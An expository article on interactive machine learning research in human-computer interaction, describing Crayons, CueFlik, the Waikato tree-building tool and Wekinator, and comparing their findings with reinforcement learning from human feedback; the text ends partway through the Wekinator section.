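# Interactive Machine Learning in Human-Computer Interaction Research before 2017, and Its Bearing on Human Feedback for Language Models

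## What is interactive machine learning?

Interactive machine learning is a way of training a computer model in a fast loop in which a person gives the model some input, immediately sees what the updated model does, corrects it, and repeats the process. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them, have worked on it since about 2001. The person in the loop is often an end user, who wants the finished model for their own purposes and usually has no training in machine learning.

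Suppose a woman wants a program that sorts her incoming email into "junk" and "not junk". Such a program is a classifier, meaning that it assigns each item to one of a set of categories. To train it, she marks old messages with the right category, called the label, and these labeled messages make up the training set. The program works on features, which are measurable properties of a message, such as the number of links in it, whether the sender is in her address book, or whether the word "unsubscribe" occurs. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that connects features to labels. A very simple rule would add two points for "unsubscribe", subtract three for a sender in the address book, and treat any message with a total above zero as junk. Training here means finding the point values (plus two, minus three) with which the rule makes the fewest mistakes on the training set.

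The woman needs the classifier to work on tomorrow's mail, and a good result on the training set is little evidence that it will. The rule may fit accidents of the training messages, such as one friend's habit of signing off with a joke about unsubscribing. So whoever builds the classifier keeps some labeled messages, called the test set, out of training and checks the classifier on them. A classifier that does well on messages it wasn't trained on is said to generalize.

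### The ordinary workflow and the interactive loop

Few people who want a classifier build it themselves. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), an overview of the field through case studies, describes how machine-learning practitioners usually build one. They collect data, often from domain experts (people who know the subject matter), choose features, clean and transform the data, pick a learning algorithm, tune its settings and assess the result, then usually return to an earlier step. A full round can take weeks. A 2014 *New York Times* report, quoted in lecture slides from the University of Washington, put the share of time data scientists spent collecting and preparing data at 50 to 80 percent, based on interviews and expert estimates. The end user's part is limited to supplying data, answering questions about the subject or commenting on the result, and practitioners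 use those comments to revise the model.

Amershi and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a project in which Rich Caruana and his collaborators worked with biochemists to group proteins by structure. Before each meeting, the practitioners computed a grouping. The biochemists might object that two proteins did not belong together, or that one group was too small. The practitioners then adjusted the settings, computed a new grouping and waited for the next meeting. Caruana's team eventually wrote algorithms that let people inspect many alternative groupings and add their objections in a single sitting.

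Amershi and colleagues distinguish interactive machine learning from the ordinary workflow by three properties of its model updates. The updates are rapid, meaning the model changes immediately in response to what the user does. They are also focused, so only a particular aspect of the model changes, and incremental, so no single update changes the model drastically. In the ordinary workflow, practitioners have often changed several things at once by the end of a cycle, and the new model can differ greatly from the old one.

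In the email case, the woman marks a newsletter as junk. A moment later three other newsletters move to the junk folder, including one she reads every week, which she marks "not junk". Because she made one small change and saw its effect, she can connect the two. If a practitioner had come back after two weeks with new features, a new algorithm and twice the data, she could have told whether the sorting was better or worse, but hardly why. For this reason, Amershi and colleagues think that people with little or no expertise can steer a model with little effort, by trial and error. However, the properties they describe are perhaps better read as design aims than as facts about every system. Dudley and Kristensson (2018), in *A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning*, warn that a model responds to the user's input, but not necessarily in a way that she finds intuitive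 or predictable.

Dudley and Kristensson also concede that an interactive system's final model could be the same as one trained in a single batch, by standard methods, on everything the user gave the system. But without watching the model fail, the user would not have known which examples to give. On their account, interaction helps when people cannot say precisely in advance what they want, or when nobody can obtain the labels beforehand. A company that already has a million reliably labeled messages should gain much less from it.

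Interactive machine learning can also save labor. Dudley and Kristensson cite a system by Wallace and colleagues (2012) that helps reviewers of published medical evidence sift through large numbers of research papers. The system used the model's predictions to mark some papers as irrelevant, and the reviewers' workload fell by about 40 percent.

A draft of *Power to the People* counts a system as interactive machine learning only if the person consciously interacts with the learner in order to improve it. Marking songs as liked on a music service to get better suggestions meets this definition, but a website that rearranges itself according to a visitor's clicks does not if the visitor isn't trying to improve it. Knox, who co-wrote the draft, sets the same requirement in the course slides *Interactive Machine Learning* by saying that the human fulfils a teaching role. The published article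 draws a looser boundary and lists recommendation services as perhaps the most familiar real-world examples. The stricter definition is more useful here because the research is largely about how people behave when they know they are teaching.

### Four assumptions that stopped holding

The contrast with ordinary machine learning also has technical consequences, which Fails and Olsen (2003) described early on in *Interactive Machine Learning*. Their system, Crayons, let designers train a pixel classifier by painting on an image. They listed four assumptions of what they called classical machine learning and claimed that none held in their setting.

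Classical machine learning assumes relatively few, carefully chosen features. The designers who used Crayons did not know which features would suit their problem, and Fails and Olsen did not want them to have to choose. Fails and Olsen therefore supplied more than 150 features per pixel and expected to need over 1,000. Any given problem would use between three and fifteen of these, and the algorithm had to select them itself.

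It also assumes that training data are limited, but a designer who paints on an image labels thousands of pixels. Each image held about 77,000 pixels, so twenty images could yield over a million training examples in a short time. In practice the number stayed around 100,000, because designers painted only the parts that needed correcting.

The assumption that data is scarce leads to another, that the classifier's main task is to turn a little training data into excellent performance on new data. Fails and Olsen reject this assumption less fully than the others, since they also say that a classifier for interactive use must generalize well. But a mistake on a new image is easier to fix in interactive use. A Crayons user could paint over it and look again, whereas the classical setting may require another round of data collection.

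The remaining assumption in classical practice is that training time is relatively unimportant, within a limit of some days. In interactive use it matters a great deal, because a designer who has to wait an hour after each brushstroke can't work interactively. More features and more examples normally make training slower, but an interactive algorithm has to handle both and still respond while the user is looking at the screen. This is why Fails and Olsen gave so much attention to the choice of algorithm.

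### Earlier roots

People were repeatedly correcting machines before anyone called the practice interactive machine learning. The clearest example is relevance feedback in search engines, where a user marks which of the returned documents were what she was looking for and the system uses her marks to run a better search. In programming by demonstration, a user performs a task and the computer derives a general procedure from it. Maulsby and Witten, who worked on agents of this type, observed that teaching a computer takes less planning and less understanding of its internal operations than programming it does, but introduces uncertainty about how the system will generalize from what the user showed it and resolve any ambiguities. Amershi and colleagues treat both traditions as part of the same subject under other names, and they warn that such scattered vocabulary can hide progress from neighboring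 fields and lead to duplicate work.

A group at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, which included Witten, used the title *Interactive machine learning* for a working paper (Ware, Frank and colleagues, 2000) and for a later version in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies* (Ware and colleagues, 2001). Amershi and colleagues credit Fails and Olsen with introducing the term to the HCI community, but that credit looks doubtful because the Waikato paper had already appeared in an HCI journal.

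The Waikato group used the term for building a decision tree by hand, rather than for painting on images. A decision tree is a classifier that assigns an item to a category through a branching series of tests (is the sender in the address book? if not, are there more than five links?). The tool shows the training set as a scatter plot, with each item as a dot colored by class, and the user picks which two features form the axes. When she sees a region that is mostly one color, she draws a shape around it. The tool turns the shape into a test, adds a branch to the tree, and shows her the remaining items. According to Ware's page for the software, *userClassifier*, she can also have a learning algorithm take over at any point in the tree.

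A recorded lesson from the University of Waikato shows a lecturer building a decision tree by hand to sort small pieces of images into seven classes, including sky, grass, brick and path. He plots the vertical position of each piece against its brightness and draws a rectangle around a cluster that is almost entirely sky. He draws another around 233 pieces of path and a few pieces from other classes, and then adds some more. After a few minutes he accepts the tree, which classifies nearly 79 percent of a separate test set correctly. He adds that J48, a standard tree-building algorithm, would produce a much better tree. J48 works from the top down and splits the whole dataset in ways that make later splits easier, while a person tends to separate one clean cluster at a time.

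Ware and colleagues reported that users, even those who were not domain experts, could often construct good classifiers without help from a learning algorithm, and that suitable techniques let them compete with state-of-the-art algorithms. People did well when a few features were enough to predict the class, but the algorithms did better when the class depended on many features in combination. The scatter plot probably explains much of this, because it shows two features at a time, and a pattern that exists only across six never appears on the screen as a cluster. Ware and colleagues also constructed an artificial example in which an expert's domain knowledge led to a much more accurate tree than the algorithms found.

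This evidence is thin. Estivill-Castro, Gilmore and Hexel (2022) point out in *Interpretable Decisions Trees via Human-in-the-Loop-Learning* that the original study had only five participants. A later evaluation with 50 university students, seven weeks into a course on the subject, confirmed several of the tool's limitations. Estivill-Castro and colleagues were presenting a rival system and had reason to stress these weaknesses, but five is still a small number of participants. The study's lasting interest is more in how it divided the work between user and algorithm. Ware's users wrote the rule themselves, with optional help from an algorithm. With Crayons, the user gave examples and the algorithm wrote the rule, and most later work in HCI adopted this second arrangement.

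### Active learning and reinforcement learning from human feedback

In both Crayons and the Waikato tool, the person decides what to do next. In active learning, the model chooses which items from an unlabeled pool a person should label, commonly those it is most uncertain about. For example, a junk filter that rates one message 99 percent likely to be junk and another 51 percent would select the second, because that label would be more informative. The aim is to reach a given accuracy with fewer labels. Amershi and colleagues note the method's success in text classification and object recognition, where paid labelers often label items over long periods. The theory assumes an oracle, a labeler who is always willing to answer and always right, but real people turned out to be much less willing.

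Human judgments also shape today's language models, programs that produce text in reply to a written request, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard form of RLHF has three steps. First, labelers, many of them paid contractors, write good replies to sample requests, and developers train the language model to imitate them. Next, the model produces several replies to the same request, and labelers say which is better. Developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts with a score which reply people would prefer. Finally, an automatic procedure adjusts the language model over many attempts so that its replies score highly with the reward model, without needing a person to judge each reply.

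Judged by Amershi and colleagues' three properties, RLHF mostly follows the ordinary machine learning workflow. A labeler who prefers one reply to another does not see the model change. The update comes later, draws on the pooled judgments of many people, and may alter the model's behavior well beyond the requests they judged. The labelers are also usually not the people who will use the model. Yet by Dudley and Kristensson's test, an interactive loop should be useful here, since hardly anyone can specify in advance what a good answer to an open question looks like. Whoever collects the judgments also faces questions that interactive machine learning had studied for over a decade: what people try to convey when they teach a machine, how consistent their labels are, and how the wording or format of a question affects the answer. The historical question is whether the developers of RLHF pipelines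 used that research's findings, reached the same findings independently, or worked without them.

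## How did Crayons let people train a classifier by painting?

By 2003 cameras were almost as cheap as a keyboard and mouse, and researchers had built interfaces that people controlled by waving a hand or pointing a laser. But Fails and Olsen wrote in *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction* that building one was beyond most programmers and far beyond most interface designers. The obstacle was the classifier that identifies which pixels show a hand or a laser spot. Once a program has located the hand, the remaining code is much like code for a mouse.

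The laser pointer shows why this classifier was hard to write. The task is easy to state as "find that red spot", but the laser is too bright for the camera's sensor, other red objects may be in view, and cheap cameras produce noisy images. A programmer had to find features that separated the spot from everything else, and in Fails and Olsen's experience the adjustments could take weeks or months. A designer who couldn't do this work could still recognize the program's mistakes, and Fails and Olsen built Crayons around that ability. They assumed users who knew visual design tools such as Visual Basic and understood that the software had to sort regions of the image into classes, but had little idea how it might do so.

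### A session with the hand tracker

A designer who wants a program that tracks people's hands first collects images of the setting, either from saved photographs or directly from a camera. A skin tracker needs images with a variety of skin colors, and a tracker that must work in changing light needs images taken in that light. She can add more images later if she finds that some conditions are missing.

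She then creates a "crayon" for each class, here a pink one for Skin and a dark blue one for Background. A transparent crayon called Nothing covers every pixel at the start and also works as an eraser. She paints some pink on the hand and some blue around it, and each painted pixel becomes a labeled training example. When she asks for a classifier, Crayons trains one and uses it to color the whole image, including the pixels she didn't paint.

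Crayons shows the photograph, the user's paint and the classifier's output as stacked layers, and she controls how transparent the upper two are. When the classifier's layer is opaque, small scattered errors to the left of the hand in the photograph stand out, but the layer hides the hand. When the layer is nearly transparent, she can see her strokes but can hardly see the classification.

In Fails and Olsen's example, the first classifier assigns too much of the image to the background. The designer paints Skin over the parts of the hand that it missed. The second classifier captures most of the hand but also marks some of the background as skin, so she paints Background there. The third separates the hand from the background well. She moves on to the next image, corrects it in the same way, and reviews the earlier images, because every correction can change the classifier's output everywhere.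 When she is satisfied, she exports the classifier as a file that any Java program can load.

Fails and Olsen call this the "paint, view, correct" loop. *Interactive machine learning*, their other 2003 paper on Crayons, describes the loop more generally as train, classify or view, and correct. That paper has 509 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. The closest earlier system they knew of was Jaimes and Chang's Visual Apprentice, a visual tool for building classifiers that find particular kinds of scene in video. It had many of the same ideas but gave the user no interactive feedback from the classifier.

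### Keeping the wait under three seconds

Fails and Olsen judged that the loop would work only if a new classifier appeared within one to three seconds. They describe the task as training on 200,000 examples with 150 features each, or 30 million values, in under three seconds on a 2003 workstation. The finished classifier also had to process a 320 by 240 pixel image in less than a quarter of a second to follow a moving hand.

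Crayons first computes features for each pixel, starting with its red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness values. A pixel in the middle of a laser spot may have the same six values as one in the middle of a large red object, so Crayons also sums each value over areas around the pixel. A red pixel in a 27-by-27 area with little other red is probably part of a small spot. The areas are the eight neighboring pixels, the surrounding 3-by-3 block and its eight neighbors of that size, the 9-by-9 block and its eight neighbors, and the whole 27-by-27 area. Counting the pixel itself, that makes 28 areas for each of the six values, or 168 features, close to the figure of around 175 that Fails and Olsen give.

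Adding up 729 pixel values for every pixel in an image would take too long. Crayons avoids this with an integral image, a table in which each entry holds the sum of all values above and to the left of one position. Adding and subtracting four entries gives the sum over a rectangle of any size.

The learning algorithm then has to find the three to fifteen features that a problem needs. Fails and Olsen rejected neural networks, which took far too long to train. The nearest-neighbor method gives a pixel the label of the most similar training pixel. It is easy to train, but slows down as examples accumulate and treats irrelevant features like relevant ones. Boosting, which combines many simple classifiers, selected features well but also trained too slowly.

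They chose decision trees, the branching series of tests that the Waikato users had built by hand. The standard algorithm builds a tree by trying each feature with a threshold, such as "is the red value above 150?", and measuring how mixed the classes are in the two resulting groups, which is called impurity. One common measure is the chance that two pixels drawn at random from a group (returning the first before drawing the second) belong to different classes. Suppose the designer has painted 50 skin pixels and 50 background pixels. If the red test puts 45 skin and 5 background pixels in one group, and 5 skin and 45 background pixels in the other, the impurity of each group is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. A useless test would leave both groups evenly mixed, with an impurity of 0.5. The algorithm picks the test with the lowest impurity and repeats the process within each group, so the tree leaves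 out features that never separate the classes.

Finding the best threshold for each feature is the slow part, because it normally requires sorting the values and checking every possible cut. Fails and Olsen instead examine only the middle twenty percent of each feature's values, choose the cut with the lowest impurity there, and then compare features as before. Every test therefore splits the examples into roughly equal groups, which keeps the tree shallow. A typical session produces about 100,000 painted pixels, and repeated halving reduces these to single examples after about 17 tests. A full search may choose cuts that separate only a few pixels at a time, and each extra level slows both training and classification.

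Fails and Olsen report that the shortcut trees were much shallower than trees from a full search and gave comparable results, but they concede that the trees were of lower quality and had less ability to learn. They argue that the designer makes up for this by correcting faster, so she gets a good classifier sooner with the weaker algorithm. Comparing the two algorithms on a fixed training set could not settle this claim, because it is about the person and the algorithm together. After the session, a slower method can train a more robust classifier on the pixels she painted and the classifications she approved.

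### Five users and four problems

Fails and Olsen tested Crayons on four problems they had already solved by conventional programming: finding skin, paper cards on a table, a robot car on a carpet and a laser spot. For each problem, they assembled training images and classified every pixel by hand. After brief training, five users worked on each problem until their classifier matched the hand classification on 98 percent of pixels.

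| Problem | Fastest (min:sec) | Slowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 3:28 | 7:00 | 5:20 |
| Paper cards | 1:25 | 3:35 | 2:30 |
| Robot car | 0:27 | 1:28 | 1:02 |
| Laser spot | 0:11 | 1:56 | 0:39 |

Fails and Olsen acknowledge that five users are too few for statistical significance but conclude that Crayons is at least a thousand times faster than programming by hand. For that to be true, the laser classifier would have to take about eleven hours to write by hand, and the skin classifier about 89 hours, or eleven working days. The skin figure is plausible given their own estimate of weeks or months. But they did not time programmers on the same tasks, and the users' times exclude collecting images. It is safer to conclude that people with brief training finished in minutes a job that had taken specialists much longer.

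The 98 percent criterion is weaker than it looks. A laser spot of 10 by 10 pixels fills about 0.13 percent of a 320-by-240 image, so a classifier that labeled every pixel as background would score 99.87 percent and pass without finding the spot. Users presumably made sure their classifiers did better than that, but we can't tell from the score. The criterion was also applied to the training images that users were painting, so it measured little of how the classifiers would do on new camera images. Fails and Olsen considered this less important than usual, since the designer can paint over new mistakes. Still, the exported classifier has to work on live video, possibly in front of people who can't correct it by painting.

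Users who painted a little, looked at the result and painted again finished sooner than those who carefully labeled many pixels between rounds. Those who tried to outguess the algorithm also took longer. Four of the five users said they focused mainly on which examples the classifier got right and wrong. Fails and Olsen had hoped for this, though the evidence is self-reported. They did not assign the working styles, so the quick iterators may have been better at the task. The study also had no comparison group that painted without seeing any output until the end, so it did not test the value of the feedback itself.

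### Corrections as training data

Painting over a classifier's mistakes produces a very different training set from labeling pixels at random. If a classifier is wrong on 2 percent of an image, about 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen pixels will fall on its errors, and the other 980 will mostly reinforce what it already does. If the user instead paints 1,000 pixels inside the misclassified regions, every one of them corrects an error. The difference is greater for rare classes, because 1,000 random pixels from the laser image would include only one or two from the spot.

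The theory of teaching offers a way to measure how much well-chosen labels help. If brightness has 1,000 levels, with skin above some unknown boundary and background below it, a teacher who knows the boundary needs only two labels, one just above it and one just below. Active learning can halve the range with each label, so it needs about ten. Random labeling needs about 700 labels for an even chance of including those two levels. A Crayons user falls somewhere between the perfect teacher and random labeling. In this simple case, the errors she sees all lie between the classifier's boundary and the true one, so her corrections land in the right region. But she can't see brightness values, let alone 175 features, so she has no way to pick the two decisive pixels.

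She does have an advantage over active learning when the classifier is confident but wrong. If all the painted pixels of a certain brown belong to hands, the classifier may mark a wooden table as skin with complete confidence. A method that selects the most uncertain pixels for labeling would pass over the table, while a person would notice the mistake at once. This is one reason to combine the two sources of labels. In *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, a 2016 theoretical analysis, Suh, Zhu and Amershi studied training in which the person chooses some of the items she labels and the computer chooses the others. They concluded that this mixture has an advantage over letting either side choose all the items.

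Corrections also distort the proportions of the training set, and a decision tree normally assigns a group of similar pixels to whichever class has more examples in it. Suppose the designer paints 900 pixels of a troublesome brown table and only 300 skin pixels of the same shade. The tree will classify that shade as background, even if most pixels of that shade in front of the real camera will belong to hands. She can correct this if she notices it, but she can't correct errors in situations that none of her images show, and seeing all her images colored correctly may persuade her that there are no such errors. Careless painting is another risk, because a stroke that spills over the edge of the hand mislabels the pixels that are hardest to classify. Fails and Olsen saw some users paint haphazardly and still get a satisfactory classifier, but they thought that haphazard painting could prevent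 this.

### Which pixels next, and when to stop

In Fails and Olsen's test, users were told to stop when their classifier reached 98 percent agreement with a hand classification. An ordinary designer would have no hand classification, and would have to decide where to paint next and whether the classifier was finished. Pace tried to help with both decisions in *Guided Interactive Machine Learning*, a master's thesis at Brigham Young University, where Crayons originated.

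Pace compared seven active learning techniques for choosing which pixels to label, both in simulations and in experiments with users. The three he designed specifically for Crayons performed about as well as the other four and needed much less computation, which matters because the whole update has to finish within a few seconds. The comparison does not establish that any of the seven works better than letting users paint over the errors they can see. Pace also proposed a display that gives the user an overview of the system's "confusion".

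Pace tested four ways of estimating a classifier's accuracy to decide when to stop training it, and found the three traditional ones ineffective in Crayons. This is probably partly because neighboring pixels in a brushstroke are nearly identical, so a pixel held back for testing often has a near copy in the training set, which makes the estimate too high. Pixels painted over old mistakes can make the estimate too low, because they come from the hardest parts of the image.

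Pace's fourth estimate reused the computation behind his three new active learning techniques, so it added little waiting time. It indicated completion better than the other three estimates, both in simulation and with users. The shared computation suggests that it measures how much confusion remains. If so, it probably has the same weakness as other methods based on uncertainty, because a classifier that confidently marks a wooden table as skin could look finished.

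## What did CueFlik show about presenting a model to its user?

A Crayons user can judge her classifier at a glance because its mistakes appear as wrongly colored patches on her photograph. A classifier that sorts a thousand images is harder to inspect. The user has to look at some of the images and infer how it treats the rest, and the interface designer decides which ones she sees. Fogarty, Tan and colleagues studied that decision in *CueFlik* (2008), using an image search program of the same name.

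### Re-ranking an image search

Image search engines match keywords, which describe the look of a picture poorly. A search for "stereo" mixes product photos with many other kinds of image. Engines of the time let people filter results by size, color or black and white, and whether a face appeared. Developers could not foresee all the distinctions people might want, so Fogarty and colleagues let users create their own filters.

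In the main CueFlik example, a user searches for "mountain" because she wants scenery, but the top results include a movie poster and a picture of a dog. She drags several scenic images into a panel to start a rule, then marks more images as matching or not matching until she is satisfied with the new ranking. She can save the rule and apply it to a later search, such as "water", whereas earlier systems that searched by example generally needed a new example with every search. She can also apply several rules at once, each with a slider from −1 to 1. A negative setting pushes matching images down the ranking.

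### Learning which kind of similarity matters

CueFlik uses the nearest-neighbor method, which Fails and Olsen had rejected for Crayons. The method's slowness matters less when a user supplies about two dozen images instead of 100,000 pixels. CueFlik deals with irrelevant features by learning how to measure distance for each rule.

CueFlik gives each image a score of 1 − P/(P + N), where P is the image's distance to the nearest matching example and N is its distance to the nearest non-matching one. An image with P = 1 and N = 3 scores 0.75, and an image equally far from both scores 0.5. CueFlik then ranks the search results by score.

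The distance between two images is a weighted sum of several measures. Some compare the images' hue, saturation, brightness or edges. One compares overall shape, and will generally treat two frontal close-ups of faces as similar. Another compares texture regardless of arrangement, so it may treat two city skylines as similar when the shape measure does not. If all these measures counted equally, even a simple rule would need a very large number of examples. CueFlik instead chooses the weights that give the lowest value of

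f = Σ D(i, j) over matching pairs + Σ D(i, j) over non-matching pairs + Σᵢ ln Σⱼ e^(−D(i, j)) over all examples,

where D is the weighted distance. The first two sums grow when examples with the same label are far apart. The last one shrinks as examples move away from each other, so the best weights bring each class together while keeping the two classes apart.

Suppose a user marks a yellow taxi and a banana as matching, and a blue car as not matching. The taxi and the banana are 0.1 apart in hue, and both are 0.8 from the car. The taxi and the car are 0.2 apart in shape, and both are 0.9 from the banana. If hue has a weight of 1 and shape a weight of 0, f is about 2.55. If the weights are reversed, f is about 3.99. The algorithm minimizes f, so it gives hue more weight, and the rule will rank other yellow things highly. If the user has marked only matching images so far, CueFlik uses random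 images from the search as temporary non-matching examples.

### The whole ranking or only its two ends

Fogarty and colleagues recruited twelve people, half of whom searched for images at most once a week and half more than five times a week. In the main task, each participant received a printed sheet of ten target images that shared a property, such as being product photos, and had up to two and a half minutes to build a rule for it. The program left the targets out of the roughly 1,000 search results on screen. The researchers scored each rule by how far, on average, it moved the hidden targets up the ranking.

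Every participant used six interfaces. Three showed the entire ranking while the user edited a rule, and the other three showed only the 50 highest-ranked and 50 lowest-ranked images. The interfaces in each group also differed in whether and how they showed images selected by active learning, most of which were about equally far from the nearest matching and non-matching examples. One put ten of these images in a separate pane, another scattered them among the other images, and the third left them out.

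Participants who saw only the two ends built better rules from fewer examples in less time. The evidence is weakest for quality, where the p-value was .044, meaning that a difference this large would appear by chance about 4 percent of the time if the displays were equally good. A second measure of quality gave .038. The p-values were .013 for the number of examples and .024 for time. Because the study had twelve participants, the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

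The active learning images had no significant effect on quality, although in theory they should have been the most useful to label. Fogarty and colleagues suggest an explanation for this and for the worse results with the full ranking. Someone who scrolls through the full ranking reaches the middle, where the rule's ranking is uncertain, and finds small inconsistencies to correct. But these images are hard to rank, and labeling many of them may shift the weights toward irrelevant features. For example, if a user building a "product photo" rule marks a stereo on a wooden shelf as matching, CueFlik may give more weight to texture and start to rank pictures of wood higher.

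Participants who saw only the two ends also left the editing view more often, perhaps to check the rule on the full set of results. If so, they saw the middle of the ranking but did not label images from it, which would suggest that the display helped mainly by limiting what they labeled.

In another task, participants built rules for the same property across three different searches. When the first rule carried over to the later searches, they gave an average of 17.4 examples and took 119 seconds, compared with 24.2 examples and 134 seconds when they started again each time. The quality did not differ significantly, so a rule learned on one search was useful on others.

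Participants also invented their own rules, including "sports action shots" and "underwater images with fish in them". Many worked surprisingly well, although CueFlik has no information about what an image depicts. Among the results for "football", for example, action shots tend to be close-ups with little of the field's color, which a rule can detect. Some participants then tried to refine a good visual rule by adding images related in meaning but different in appearance. The ranking changed in ways they found unpredictable, because they expected the visual part of the rule to stay fixed. They had seen no reason to doubt that CueFlik had learned about sport, since the high-ranked images showed athletes.

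### Overviews of what the rule has learned

The better display in the 2008 study both showed fewer images and chose the ones CueFlik was most certain about, so either difference could explain the result. Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues suspected in *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning* (2009) that the benefit came from showing fewer images, and that more varied images would work better. Images rank highest because they closely resemble ones the user has already marked, so labeling them adds little information.

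Amershi and colleagues first divided the search results into a matching and a non-matching region, then selected images to represent each. One method treats this like spreading a limited number of thermometers across a building. For each candidate image, it estimates how poorly the images already chosen predict it and divides this by how poorly the remaining images predict it. It then picks the candidate with the highest ratio, which is unlike the images already chosen but typical of those that remain, and repeats the process. Another method finds the main ways in which the images vary and shows seven images along each of them. They also tested a version of each method that displayed the selected images beside the images most similar to them, to help users see what a group had in common.

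Twenty people each used all four overviews and the 2008 display of best and worst matches. Every interface showed 42 images from each region, so the number of images could not explain any differences. With each interface, participants trained one easy rule and one difficult rule, with up to four minutes for each. Amershi and colleagues again hid ten targets, but now scored a rule by the targets' average position in the ranking, where a lower number is better. They also recorded when each participant first came within 5 percent of their best score on that task.

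| | Best and worst matches | Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average target position, best rule | 149 | 128 |
| Time to reach best rule | 120 s | 108 s |
| Average target position, final rule | 223 | 178 |
| Total time | 176 s | 197 s |

Participants using overviews produced significantly better rules, both best and final, and their time to the best rule did not differ significantly. They spent more time in total because they continued for longer after reaching their best rule. *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* (Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues, 2011) later claimed that they also reached their best rules with fewer examples. The 2009 data support a weaker claim, because the number of images did not differ significantly. Participants using overviews did need somewhat fewer labeling actions (6.4 against 8.6, at the edge of significance), since a single action could label several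 images.

Showing neighbors made the rules worse. The best rules put the targets at position 119 on average without neighbors and 138 with them. Some participants also complained that too many images were duplicates. The total was fixed at 42 images, so each neighbor replaced an image that would have shown something different.

The two experiments show that the user judges the rule by the images on screen and picks her next labels from them, so the designer who chooses those images influences both her opinion of the model and its training data. These two uses can conflict. The best and worst matches make a rule easy to judge but offer little worth labeling, while images from the middle are supposed to be informative but encourage corrections that may do harm. In their 2014 overview of the field, Amershi and colleagues conclude that interfaces should balance the needs of the user and the learning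 algorithm, instead of serving the user alone. Anyone who shows a person part of a model's behavior has to strike this balance, including the designers of recent interfaces for comparing language-model outputs.

### When more labels make a rule worse

In the 2009 experiment, participants using the best and worst matches spent 56 of their 176 seconds labeling after they had reached their best rule, and those using overviews spent 89 of 197. On average, the rules got worse during this time. The targets dropped 74 positions with the best and worst matches and 49 with the overviews, a difference that was only marginally significant (p = .065). In a short workshop paper, *Designing for End-User Interactive Concept Learning in CueFlik*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2009) use the term "decay" for when a user keeps adding examples that are hurting the model.

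Under CueFlik's scoring formula, a single label can raise the score of an image that does not match the user's idea. If such an image lies at distance 3 from the nearest matching example and 1 from the nearest non-matching one, its score is 0.25, which places it low in the ranking. If the user then marks a borderline picture as matching, and that picture lies 0.5 from the image, the score rises to 0.67. Every other image near the borderline picture rises as well, including ones that are not on screen. The new label also changes the weights, which can alter every distance in the set.

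The figures for decay probably overstate the harm done by further labeling, however. Amershi and colleagues identified each participant's best rule afterwards, from the whole record of the task. If a rule's quality went up and down at random, its last value would usually be worse than its best, even if further labeling did no harm on average. A comparison with participants who had to stop earlier would have separated random variation from harm caused by labeling. In either case, though, the user loses by ending up with a worse rule than one she had earlier.

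Participants had trouble telling when a rule had stopped improving. The instructions asked them to be quick and accurate, and they could move on whenever they felt that further work wasn't helping. One participant remarked that "as I kept going it did worse", and another could not tell whether more data was better. Amershi and colleagues suspect that overviews made this judgment harder, even as they improved the labels, because overviews show more of the less typical images. A user who sees varied images will usually find one that looks wrong, and may take it as a reason to continue.

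### Undo and a graph of past models

Someone who notices that a rule has become worse can recover by returning to an earlier version. The 2009 interfaces gave participants little help with this, and many could not do it. In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) traced the omission to an assumption in earlier research that the system should ask the person only "what class is this object?" A person who always answers correctly never needs to undo an answer. They wanted users to consider how different labels would affect the system, and to try several versions of a model before settling on one.

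The researchers therefore added tools to CueFlik for revising and comparing models. Users could undo and redo actions, remove individual examples or return to an earlier model. A history display showed the top-ranked images of recent models and a graph of each model's estimated reliability. CueFlik estimated reliability by leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains a model on all the labeled examples except one, checks whether it classifies that one correctly, and repeats this for every example.

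Participants used revision in 68 percent of the tasks where it was available, and one said that working without it "felt a little like typing on a keyboard without a backspace key". With revision, they reached better final models in the same amount of time. According to the 2010 paper, this improvement was for difficult concepts.

Amershi and colleagues reported in 2011 that participants who had the history display spent more time and performed more actions, but their models were no better overall. Some treated the graph as a score to maximize, and one admitted to wanting it to go up "instead of concentrating on [the results]". The 2014 overview nevertheless credits the improvement to the history display and revision together.

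The graph was a poor target because the user's own examples determined it. Suppose she has labeled ten images and the method classifies eight correctly, for an estimated accuracy of 80 percent. If she adds ten near copies of images it already gets right, the estimate rises to 18 out of 20, or 90 percent, while the ranking of everything else may hardly change. Near copies had caused Pace similar trouble in Crayons. Correctly labeling a difficult image can lower the estimate even when it improves the rule.

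Amershi and colleagues saw some decay in every condition, even with revision. Undo helps only if the user notices that her last few labels made the model worse, and in CueFlik the errors may be among hundreds of images she isn't looking at.

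## How did Wekinator change the people who trained it?

Someone who trains a musical instrument can test it more directly than a CueFlik user could test a rule, because she can play it and listen.

The designer of an electronic instrument has to decide what sound each movement makes, whereas in a violin physics determines it. Sensors measure the player's movement, and a function called the mapping converts the measurements into numerical settings for a program that synthesizes the sound. The mapping is hard to write by hand. The two synthesis programs that a group of Princeton composers used most had nine or more settings each, and the effect of one setting depended on the others. But a composer who can't write the function can still make a gesture and choose the sound that should go with it.

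*A Meta-Instrument for Interactive, On-the-Fly Machine Learning* (Fiebrink, Trueman and Cook, 2009) introduced Wekinator, a program that learns mappings from such pairs. Fiebrink built it on Weka, the University of Waikato's library of learning algorithms, and named it after the library. Wekinator trains a separate model for each setting of the synthesis program. It uses a classifier for settings with a few fixed values and a neural network for settings that vary continuously. A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights, which training changes until the outputs come close to the recorded ones.

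The network also gives an output for every gesture between the recorded ones. Suppose a musician pairs a low hand with a pitch of 200 hertz and a high hand with 800. At half height she may hear 500 hertz, or 350, because two examples don't determine the pitch in between. With nine settings changing at once, the positions in between can produce sounds that nobody chose.

### One training session

Fiebrink's doctoral thesis, *Real-time Human Interaction with Supervised Learning Algorithms for Music Composition and Performance* (2011), describes how a performer might build a drum machine controlled by hand gestures in front of a laptop camera. The drum program has one setting, the number of loops it plays at once. Label 0 plays a steady bass beat, and label 1 adds a faster hi-hat. The performer holds her hand in one position while Wekinator records camera features with label 0, then in a second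 position while it records them with label 1.

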